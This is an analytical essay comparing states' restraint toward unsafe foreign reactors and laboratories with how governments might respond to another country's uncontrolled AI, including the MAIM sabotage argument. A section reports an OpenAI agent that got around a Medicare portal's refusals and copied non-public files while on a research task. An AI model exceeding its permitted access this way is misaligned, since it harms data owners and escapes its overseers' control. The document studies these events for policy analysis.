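Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, is the most useful comparison with Juragua. Neither reactor had fuel in its core. Each belonged to a state that had no nuclear weapons and faced a hostile state with a much stronger air force. A strike on either would have been illegal on the ordinary reading of the law. Iraq, unlike Cuba, had even joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

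The main difference was that Israel expected Iraq to use the reactor for a bomb. Benjamin-Alvarado and Belkin found little evidence of a weapons programme in Cuba, despite rumours spread by defectors. They report that the Soviet Union had insisted that Cuba sign three IAEA inspection agreements covering its power plants and research reactors.

American conduct towards Cuba also depended on what the United States feared. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union placed missiles on the island, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, they told him that a surgical strike was the only way to respond. He chose a naval blockade instead. Military leaders were thus willing to recommend attacking Cuba when the danger was a weapon, even though a nuclear superpower might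 have retaliated.

Whether a reactor would shift the balance of power therefore explains why states bombed some reactors and left others alone better than any other explanation does. This also fits the theory of preventive war, since an unsafe power station adds little to its owner's strength.

The comparison with Osirak is imperfect because Israel thought it had only weeks or months before the reactor started, and nobody faced such a deadline in Cuba. The reported American strike on Iran's Darkhovin site in July 2026 suggests that a state may attack without one, since construction there had barely begun. But the two countries were already at war, so the strike is weaker evidence than a peacetime attack would be.

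### Did the danger look small, or did it come to light too late?

The amount governments were willing to pay is a rough measure of how much they feared the reactors. Donors spent less than a tenth of the estimated cost of replacing the riskiest plants. Governments that would not pay for replacements were unlikely to go to war over the same reactors.

Fear varied with distance, but even Germany, which seems to have been more frightened than the United States, asked only for money and better management.

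American officials had fairly reassuring advice about Cuba's Juragua plant. The State Department told GAO that American nuclear experts thought a leak beyond the site was considerably less likely there than at a reactor like Chernobyl's. The American Nuclear Society's *Cuban Agreement Awakens Memories of Juragua* calls the plant's containment remarkably similar to Western ones. Benjamin-Alvarado and Belkin describe a far worse forecast from critics, with an 18-mile zone in which nothing could survive and serious health risks out to 200 miles. Key West is about 180 miles from the plant, so on this forecast the worst destruction would have stayed in and around Cuba and the wider zone would have just reached Florida.

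Few people outside the Soviet Union paid attention to its reactors before 1986, but some Western scholars knew about the debate over their safety, though not the secret details of the design. *Esoteric Policy Debate* (2009) discusses arguments over nuclear safety in the Soviet Union and East Germany. Despite its online date, its figures suggest that it was written in the early 1980s, when Soviet planners wanted nuclear power to grow from about 5 to 14 per cent of generating capacity in five years.

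Late recognition could explain why nobody acted against Chernobyl's Unit 4, but not the response to the other RBMKs, whose dangers Western governments discussed for years while the reactors kept running. The accident also drew attention to other types of plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *History of the Cuban Commercial Nuclear Program*, Chernobyl almost doomed the Juragua project.

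Laboratories fit this explanation much better. The Sverdlovsk leak was over before foreigners heard about it. If COVID-19 did come from a laboratory, bombing the building in 2020 would not have helped people already infected in other countries. It would also have destroyed records that could have settled the question of the virus's origin.

### Cheaper levers and the law

The prospect of money or EU membership explains a lot about which kind of pressure governments chose. The pressure was stronger when the reward was closer. In 1995, Austria threatened to block Slovakia's entry to the EU if it finished the Mochovce plant without accepting Western terms. Van Oudenaren thinks the threat was weak because Slovakia was unlikely to join soon. By 1999, an invitation to accession talks was within reach, and the same kind of threat worked.

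If governments held back from force mainly because they had other leverage, they should have begun to discuss force when that leverage failed, but they did not. When Bulgaria restarted Kozloduy 1 in October 1995, the European Parliament unanimously passed a resolution demanding that it shut the reactor down, and EU environment ministers came under pressure to boycott a conference in Sofia. The European Commission then paid for tests. The EU still had better leverage to try, so one would expect it to move from one failed measure to another. Russia ignored its promises to the donors and did not want EU membership, and the donors accepted that its reactors would keep running. But Russia had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may have stopped anyone from going further.

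International law was broadly the same in every case, so its effect is hard to measure. It did not stop Israel from bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. It probably had more effect by shaping what governments expected of each other. Governments treated a power station as the business of the state that owned it, and many had reactors of their own that neighbours disliked. The United States, which had refused to give outsiders authority over its own plants, had good reason to avoid setting a precedent that a state may bomb a neighbour's reactor because it considers it unsafe.

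### The cases side by side

The table gives a judgement on whether each condition held in each case. The last column lists the condition that contributed most to aid, pressure or inaction instead of a strike. The table leaves out the American-funded laboratories in Ukraine because Russia mainly alleged weapons work there.

| Case | Strike would release hazard | Owner could retaliate | Owner wanted safety | No power shift | Harm looked small | Cheaper levers | Law against it | Recognised late | Explains most |
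|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, later Russian, reactors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Retaliation |
| Bulgaria, Slovakia, Lithuania | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Cheaper levers |
| Armenia | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Release of the hazard |
| Juragua, Cuba | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No power shift |
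| Temelín, Czech Republic | Once fuelled | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Cheaper levers |
| Astravets, Belarus | Once fuelled | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Retaliation |
| Sverdlovsk | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Retaliation |
| Beijing, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Owner wanted safety |
| Wuhan | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not after 2019 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Recognised late |

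Some entries are open to argument. Lithuania feared that Astravets would strengthen Moscow's hold over the region's electricity, so the plant did shift the balance of power slightly. Sverdlovsk is the only case in which outsiders had strong grounds to suspect a weapons programme, but the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, and the leak harmed nobody abroad.

Austria's restraint over Temelín also suggests that the eight explanations leave out the relationship between the two governments. Austria and the Czech Republic were peaceful neighbours about to share EU membership, so an Austrian air raid would have been absurd whatever the reactor's condition. The eight explanations matter most when the two governments are already hostile, which was true in only a few of the cases.

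### Cuba as the hard test

Most of the easy explanations for the lack of strikes do not fit Cuba. It was a weak state close to the United States, the two governments were enemies, and Congress had said that a working reactor would count as aggression. In September 1992 the plant had no fuel, and workers had installed only about 37 per cent of the first reactor's equipment. The reactor vessel and steam generators were outdoors, and American aircraft could have destroyed them without releasing any radioactivity.

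Retaliation was a smaller risk with Cuba than it would have been with Russia, but it still mattered. Russians did or supervised all the critical work at the plant, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuba Goes Nuclear* put the number of Soviet experts there at 450 in 1991, so a raid might have killed citizens of a nuclear power. Congress was aware of their presence in 1996, when the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* required the President to report on the withdrawal from the plant of personnel from former Soviet states. In the passage containing the threat, Congress also accused Castro of "continuing blackmail to unleash another wave of Cuban refugees", so it knew Cuba could hurt the United States without using military force.

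American officials also acted as though an accident was not their greatest worry. A regulator and two people from the American nuclear industry visited the plant in October 1989. In September 1991 Castro's son, who ran the Cuban atomic energy commission, asked for a formal safety agreement before any more visits. The State Department refused because it thought an agreement would signal acceptance of a plant in a country that had not joined the nuclear treaties, and that Cuba would use it as propaganda. It offered to arrange visits case by case instead.

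A government frightened enough to consider bombing the plant would probably have inspected it first when given the chance. The State Department could argue that stopping the plant altogether, as it hoped to do, would have removed the danger more thoroughly than any inspection. But it still gave up reliable information about a reactor that might one day operate close to Florida.

The critics who thought the reactors most dangerous also did not call for an attack. In Crusade's *Cuban Chernobyl*, Roger Robinson, a former official on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, said the reactors would arguably be the most dangerous in the world. He thought the only solution was to tear the plant down and rebuild it, preferably after Castro had gone. He complained that the Clinton administration seemed ready to accept the reactors if Cuba made them safe, and that it had been too gentle with Russia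 and the European suppliers. The magazine was partisan and Robinson exaggerated, which makes it more significant that he did not ask for a strike.

Cuba's poverty largely kept the Juragua reactors from being finished, which a strike might otherwise have done. Russia gave Cuba $30 million in September 1993 to mothball the site, which suggests that neither government expected to finish it soon. They still formed a joint venture in May 1999 to complete the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Will the Juragua Nuclear Power Station be Completed?*. Global Energy Monitor's *Juragua nuclear power plant* dates the cancellation of both reactors to 2000. Throughout that time, an American president had almost nothing to lose by waiting.

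The Cuban case is therefore less decisive than it seems. It shows that a hostile and much stronger neighbour may leave an unfuelled reactor alone, even after its own legislature has threatened a response. But the United States never had to choose between striking the reactor and letting it operate. If Russia had delivered the fuel in 1997, Clinton would have had a few months to bomb the plant without causing a radioactive release.

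American threats against Cuba have since followed other disputes. *The Next Caribbean Crisis?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, assesses American military options against the island in 2026. That dispute followed the American capture of Venezuela's president and a cut in Cuba's oil supplies. By then Cuba had had no reactor project for about 26 years.

### Did anyone consider a strike?

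Perhaps nobody proposed a strike, so governments never had to choose restraint. *Chernobyl Times Two* (Feulner, 1995) argued that the United States could do little about Cuba's plant short of a military strike, "which no one is seriously contemplating". Edwin Feulner, the president of the Heritage Foundation, wanted the harshest possible policy towards Castro and had no reason to hide support for an attack. He isn't a reliable source on the engineering, because he wrongly claimed that the reactors had the same design as Chernobyl's. He also could not see secret military plans, and he was writing six months before Congress made its threat.

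If he was right, some of the eight explanations are much weaker, because officials who never discussed a strike did not reject one over fallout, the Russians on the site or the UN Charter. Explanations about motive are less affected, because a government has no reason to plan an attack on a plant that poses little military threat, seems unlikely to explode, and has an owner who also wants it to be safe.

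However, officials sometimes don't discuss an option because everyone already knows what is wrong with it. German ministers knew without a study that bombing a Soviet reactor could start a nuclear war. If the records don't mention strikes, that could mean that nobody thought of them or that they seemed too obviously foolish to write down.

Records from the time could help tell these explanations apart. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published papers from the 1962 crisis that show how the Joint Chiefs prepared contingency plans against Cuba. Similar papers from the 1990s might show whether military planners ever listed Juragua as a target. If they planned attacks on Cuba in detail but left out the reactor, that would be good evidence that accident risk never seemed worth a strike. If they listed it, their estimates of casualties and fallout would show which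 consequences of a strike they took seriously. German and Austrian cabinet minutes would be useful for the European reactors, and Cuban and Russian papers might show whether the owners ever expected an attack.

In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leaders would accept action against China's nuclear programme. A record of the instruction survives, but historians disagree about whether he had a military strike in mind.

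American agencies normally declassify their papers after 25 years, so many from Clinton's first term should now be open, but the rules exempt war plans that are still in use. The most useful document would be whatever Clinton's staff wrote in March 1996 about the phrase "an appropriate response". A legal memorandum that listed only sanctions would support the view that his government never considered a strike. If the staff discussed bombing the plant and gave reasons against it, historians could compare those reasons with the eight explanations.

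## What has been said and done about another country's uncontrolled AI?

Archives may one day show whether American officials considered bombing Cuba's reactor, but the argument that states will use force over another country's uncontrolled AI has already been published. Governments have so far responded much more mildly. Australia demanded an explanation from an American company and began to plan new laws, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

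### The argument that states will sabotage a rival's AI

The argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A government that hurries to get ahead in AI may lose control of a very powerful system, which would endanger every country.
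2. If it keeps control, it could dominate its rivals, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation, so it would still threaten their survival.
3. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They are able to stop it, by means that range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a system's training to physical attacks on data centres.
5. Every government knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

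They compare the result to Mutual Assured Destruction, in which no nuclear power attacks another because both would be destroyed. They think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, and recommend making it more stable.

On this argument, a rival doesn't have to predict whether the project will stay under control. Let $c$ be the chance that it does not, $L$ the rival's loss if control fails, and $D$ its loss if the other government keeps control and dominates it. The rival's expected loss is

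$$cL + (1-c)D.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues treat both outcomes as threats to survival, so $L$ and $D$ are about equal and the sum hardly depends on $c$. A government that trusts American engineers completely therefore has about as much reason to act as one that thinks they will certainly fail.

### What if the only fear is loss of control?

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases most of its case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on power. Its abstract defines MAIM as a response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and does not mention loss of control in that definition. Its historical examples both concern weapons. They are Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American thoughts of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

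If a government does not expect a rival to dominate it, $D$ is zero and its expected loss is $cL$, where $c$ is the probability that the rival loses control. If $L$ is 100, the expected loss is 50 when $c$ is one half and only 1 when $c$ is 1 per cent. Experts disagree about $c$ by at least that much. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that disagreement by appealing to the fear of domination, but anyone arguing from loss of control alone would have to settle it.

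More countries would have reason to fear an uncontrolled AI than to fear conquest by the country that built it. Britain does not expect the United States to conquer it, but an uncontrolled American AI could hurt Britain as much as it hurt China. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They think that if a state began an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI research designs its own successors, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned. They don't claim that the allies would sabotage the research.

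*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates MAIM as three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, which makes the probability of all three about 25 per cent. He mentions loss of control only to support the first claim, writing that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China than American dominance.

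Some of Delaney's considerations change when a government fears only loss of control. In the table, the middle column follows Delaney and the right-hand column applies the same point to such a government.

| Consideration | If China fears American power | If China fears only loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| China has nuclear weapons | It may feel safe enough not to attack | The threat of retaliation might not deter an AI system |
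| China can copy American AI quickly | It may never fall far behind, so it need not attack | A copied system could also escape control |
| The United States promises not to overthrow China's government | The promise is hard to believe | The promise does not address the fear |
| China limits its own AI in return for American limits | Each side gives up a chance to dominate | Each side also removes a danger to itself |

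The fear of loss of control therefore makes China feel less safe, but it also gives China a better reason to bargain. A government that sabotaged a foreign project out of this fear could hardly keep racing to develop its own AI. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too.

### Would a government see the danger in time?

Delaney, his colleague Peter Wildeford, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that governments would understand the stakes early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on foreign technology and that military hackers prepare attacks on it even when the stakes are low. They also think Chinese analysts are as alert to the issue as American ones.

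Their reply is convincing about preparation but less so about the decision to attack, which a political leader would have to make. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever reach superintelligence.

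A government that understood the danger would still have to detect it. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argues that states can't see much of each other's AI work and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real, but say that any race to superintelligence creates them and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed limits. That is a fair defence of their recommendation, but it also implies that states may sabotage projects by mistake until such inspections exist.

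Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, but they don't say which projections. Delaney says the change might instead be too gradual to cross an obvious line, because a country could keep adding computing power in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja all note that vague limits can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies.

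Loss of control is harder to detect than growing power, because even the developer may not notice it. In Australia in 2026, OpenAI took almost two months to discover what one of its agents had done. Foreign spies would probably have done worse, although they could observe a project that filled several data centres more easily than the work of a single agent.

### Would sabotage work, and what would it start?

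Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a government that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A simple calculation makes the point. Let $V$ be the value of succeeding, $K$ the cost of trying and $s$ the chance that sabotage ends the project. Racing is worth more than stopping whenever

$$(1-s)V > K, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 1 - \frac{K}{V}.$$

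If success were worth ten times the project's cost, a government would keep racing unless it thought sabotage had at least a 90 per cent chance of ending the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state can use small attacks to communicate alarm, and the racing government must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If protection tripled the cost in the example, the threshold would fall from 90 to 70 per cent. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so the attacker could end up no better off. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs against such resistance.

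The racing government's own fear of an accident could deter it much more strongly. Suppose it valued the prize at 10 and the loss from an accident at 50, and saw a 20 per cent chance of losing control. It would expect to gain 8 and lose 10, so it would not race even if nobody threatened sabotage. The governments that do race will therefore mostly be those that think an accident is unlikely. They may think a rival who attacks in the name of safety only wants to hold them back.

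Hendrycks and Khoja have fairly strong evidence that attacks could succeed. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Delaney accepts that a country could move the work into protected sites or spread it among many sites, but he thinks this would take a lot of time and money.

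Delaney gives several reasons why China might hold back, including fear of escalation. The United States might retaliate fiercely against an attack on its soil, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes because governments already treat them as fairly normal. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence.

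That answer depends on the fear that a rival is seeking dominance. A government that loses control of its AI by mistake has made no such attempt, and on the ordinary reading of the law an accident is not an armed attack. One could still call the government reckless if it had knowingly let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the danger better, and note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

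Loss of control matters most in Delaney's discussion of what states should do, as opposed to what they will do. If nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause, he reasons, it is essential to force the United States to slow down, even if that means some strikes. If a nuclear war would be bad enough and sabotage made one likely enough, avoiding escalation comes first. He does not choose between these two positions, and the choice depends on how hard it is to make such a system safe, which nobody knows.

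Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path". No government has admitted to sabotaging a foreign AI project for fear that people would lose control of it, though successful sabotage could have been mistaken for a technical fault.

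### An American agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The first detailed case of a government responding to a foreign company's AI acting outside its limits involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers asked an internal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to find figures on public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent was looking for spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria.

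The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals, copied non-public statistics and internal files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The government believes the agent reached no personal information.

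Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister gave to parliament, to reconstruct much of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing billions of training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public reports security flaws |
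| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

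Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. The Australian public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and knew for another 29 days without telling the government. Officials then took two weeks to confirm the report, pass it upwards and announce it.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and that both the delay and the way the company gave notice were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to a parliamentary committee on AI, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),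 published on 28 September, called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for the October hearing. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought partial information was better than none. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more.

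Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. This had let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is much faster than 83 days, but the 48-hour figure comes from the company and concerns a single case.

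On 27 October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, listed "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The defence minister, Richard Marles, urged Australians to update their computers and harden their systems. Kwon had given website owners similar advice, which was sensible but put some of the burden of his company's failures on them.

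### Could anyone be punished?

Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said that it did not intend the activity. The agent had kept going after the portal refused it, but a court can't try a computer program, and the company's staff could say that they didn't want the breach or know of it.

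HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legal position is less certain than this suggests, because the police explanation doesn't show that the breach was lawful and HeadTopics only reposts other outlets' articles. The practical result seems clearer, since HeadTopics says that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences and that Albanese described the breach as minor.

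The taskforce recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, relaying the BBC). Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, and the argument in court would be about which precautions were reasonable. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

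The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings. According to some headlines, AI companies would have to report incidents, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

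Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator. His government is also considering requiring companies to publish a safety framework and let outsiders evaluate their models, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian site relaying The Guardian. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. That protection would matter a good deal, because a company that expects to be prosecuted for reporting has a reason to keep quiet. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

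The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki, and the European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to Fortune (2026). Under the same 15-day limit in Australia, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been two weeks late.

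### A warning channel with little to carry

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting incidents involving "SI", or super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's statement the next day called them "AI incidents", and neither statement defines an incident. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November.

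Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China alert channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still being developed. Trump and Xi met in China later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. By early December neither government had publicly reported using the channel.

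Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that, more basically, neither government reliably receives the information it would need to pass on. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wide powers over its companies and has recently required safeguards against loss of control, but it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies.

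If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's website in June instead of an Australian one, and the company had behaved the same way, OpenAI would have known about the intrusion by 12 August. No federal law would have required it to tell Washington, so Washington might have had nothing to pass on to Beijing. If Chinese security staff had found the intrusion first, they would have had to decide whether it was a research tool's mistake or an American spying operation. A call from Washington could help them decide if Beijing believed it, but both governments have a reason to describe deliberate hacking as an accident.

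### Why this record is thin

The Australian case is poor evidence of how a government would respond to a dangerous foreign AI. The agent copied some statistics and internal files, and nobody has reported that it harmed a patient or stopped a service. The incident was also not a full loss of control, in which the people responsible cannot reliably stop or correct a system. OpenAI was not watching its agent closely enough, but it had not tried and failed to stop it.

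Australia is also an ally of the United States and depends on it for defence. It would not have considered sabotaging an American company even if the agent had done far more damage. Marles said after the review that Australia had to engage with the leading AI companies. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, so the government could summon its executives and threaten it with new laws. Australia would have no such leverage over a secret government laboratory in a hostile country.

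Most of the known cases are also ones that a company chose to disclose. Another developer might find a similar breach and say nothing, and the victim might never learn of it. MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, and no AI accident has become public in which one of these countries' systems harmed the other country.

We might not have learned much even from a more serious accident. The Australian Signals Directorate's October report also said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia or its allies. Australia did not respond with force to those intrusions either, although they were deliberate and came from unfriendly states.

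## Which parts of the reactor and laboratory record apply to AI?

Eight conditions may explain why governments responded to unsafe foreign reactors and laboratories with aid, pressure or inaction instead of strikes. The threat of retaliation would still restrain one nuclear power from attacking another over uncontrolled AI. But the condition that best explained the record, that an unsafe plant added little to its owner's power, would not hold for advanced AI, which would add a great deal.

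### Do nuclear comparisons suit AI?

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history, lists the usual objections. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to find and count than uranium. AI changes faster than governments can negotiate, and private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the atomic bomb.

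Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add the objection that nobody has an instrument for AI comparable to the one inspectors used on Soviet missiles. An American-Soviet treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers are learning to trace how an AI model produces its answers, but their methods don't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

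These objections mostly concern bombs and arms control. Reactors and laboratories are a closer analogy for losing control of AI, because foreign governments feared accidents there. Like a microbe, an AI system is hard to detect and easy to copy, so in those respects it resembles a dangerous laboratory strain more than a reactor.

Speed is a serious objection to applying either the reactor or the laboratory record to AI. Bulgaria closed the last of its old reactors at Kozloduy thirteen and a half years after it accepted a grant from donors, and few people expect AI to change so slowly.

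The review argues, in reply to the critics, that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which policies that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI.

### The eight explanations, one by one

The table gives a judgement on whether each explanation would still restrain a government that feared another country's AI.

| Explanation for restraint | Reactors and laboratories | AI of a rival nuclear power | AI of a weak state |
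|---|---|---|---|
| A strike would release the hazard | Yes, except at unfuelled reactors | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| The owner could retaliate | In some cases | Yes | A little, unless it has a strong protector |
| The owner wanted safety | At least partly | Only if it believes in the danger | Only if it believes in the danger |
| No power shift | In almost every case | No | Probably not |
| The harm looked limited | In some cases | Disputed | Disputed |
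| Cheaper levers than force | Strong with candidates for the European Union (EU) | Few | Many |
| Law and custom against force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger recognised too late | In some cases | Possible for a particular accident | Possible for a particular accident |

A data centre contains chips, cables and cooling equipment, so bombing it would release nothing comparable to fallout. But the AI system could remain a danger if copies exist elsewhere. A trained system is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. They add that developers can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training to other sites. A developer might also hurriedly restart from a backup with weaker safeguards, so a strike could still lead to an accident.

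A strike on one building could not stop an AI system that had already spread to other machines. A government would therefore have to attack before the system could spread, when it would know least about whether the system was dangerous. Israel faced a similar deadline at Osirak, because it wanted to bomb the reactor before Iraq loaded the fuel.

Fear of retaliation still gives nuclear powers a strong reason for restraint towards each other. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But a government can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. It would know who launched a missile, but it might mistake a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault. The threat of retaliation therefore protects a data centre better against strikes than against sabotage.

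An owner's interest in safety depends on how likely it thinks an accident is. After Chernobyl, nobody could claim that an RBMK would never explode. No AI accident has provided similar proof, and a developer who thinks an accident unlikely may suspect that foreign critics only want to slow it down. The Soviet Union also suffered more from Chernobyl than other countries did, whereas an uncontrolled AI might endanger every country equally. Its builder would then bear no more of the harm than anyone else, but would get most of the benefit for as long as the system worked.

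The clearest difference from AI is that fitting a reactor with better pumps did not change the balance of power between states, whereas a government that could build and control a far more capable AI might gain military and economic advantages over everyone else.

This also undermines the case for safety aid. Suppose a rival will dominate its neighbours if it keeps control of its AI, and the neighbours would lose as much from domination as from an accident. Any aid that cut the chance of an accident would raise the chance of domination by the same amount, so the neighbours would gain nothing by paying for it.

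People disagree about how much harm to expect from uncontrolled AI. The incidents of 2026 did little damage, and officials who judged by them would treat AI much as governments already treat hacking. Officials who accepted Rendall and colleagues' argument would think one failure could be catastrophic for every country. Western governments would not pay to replace the riskiest reactors even after Chernobyl, so officials who expect limited harm will probably do little about AI.

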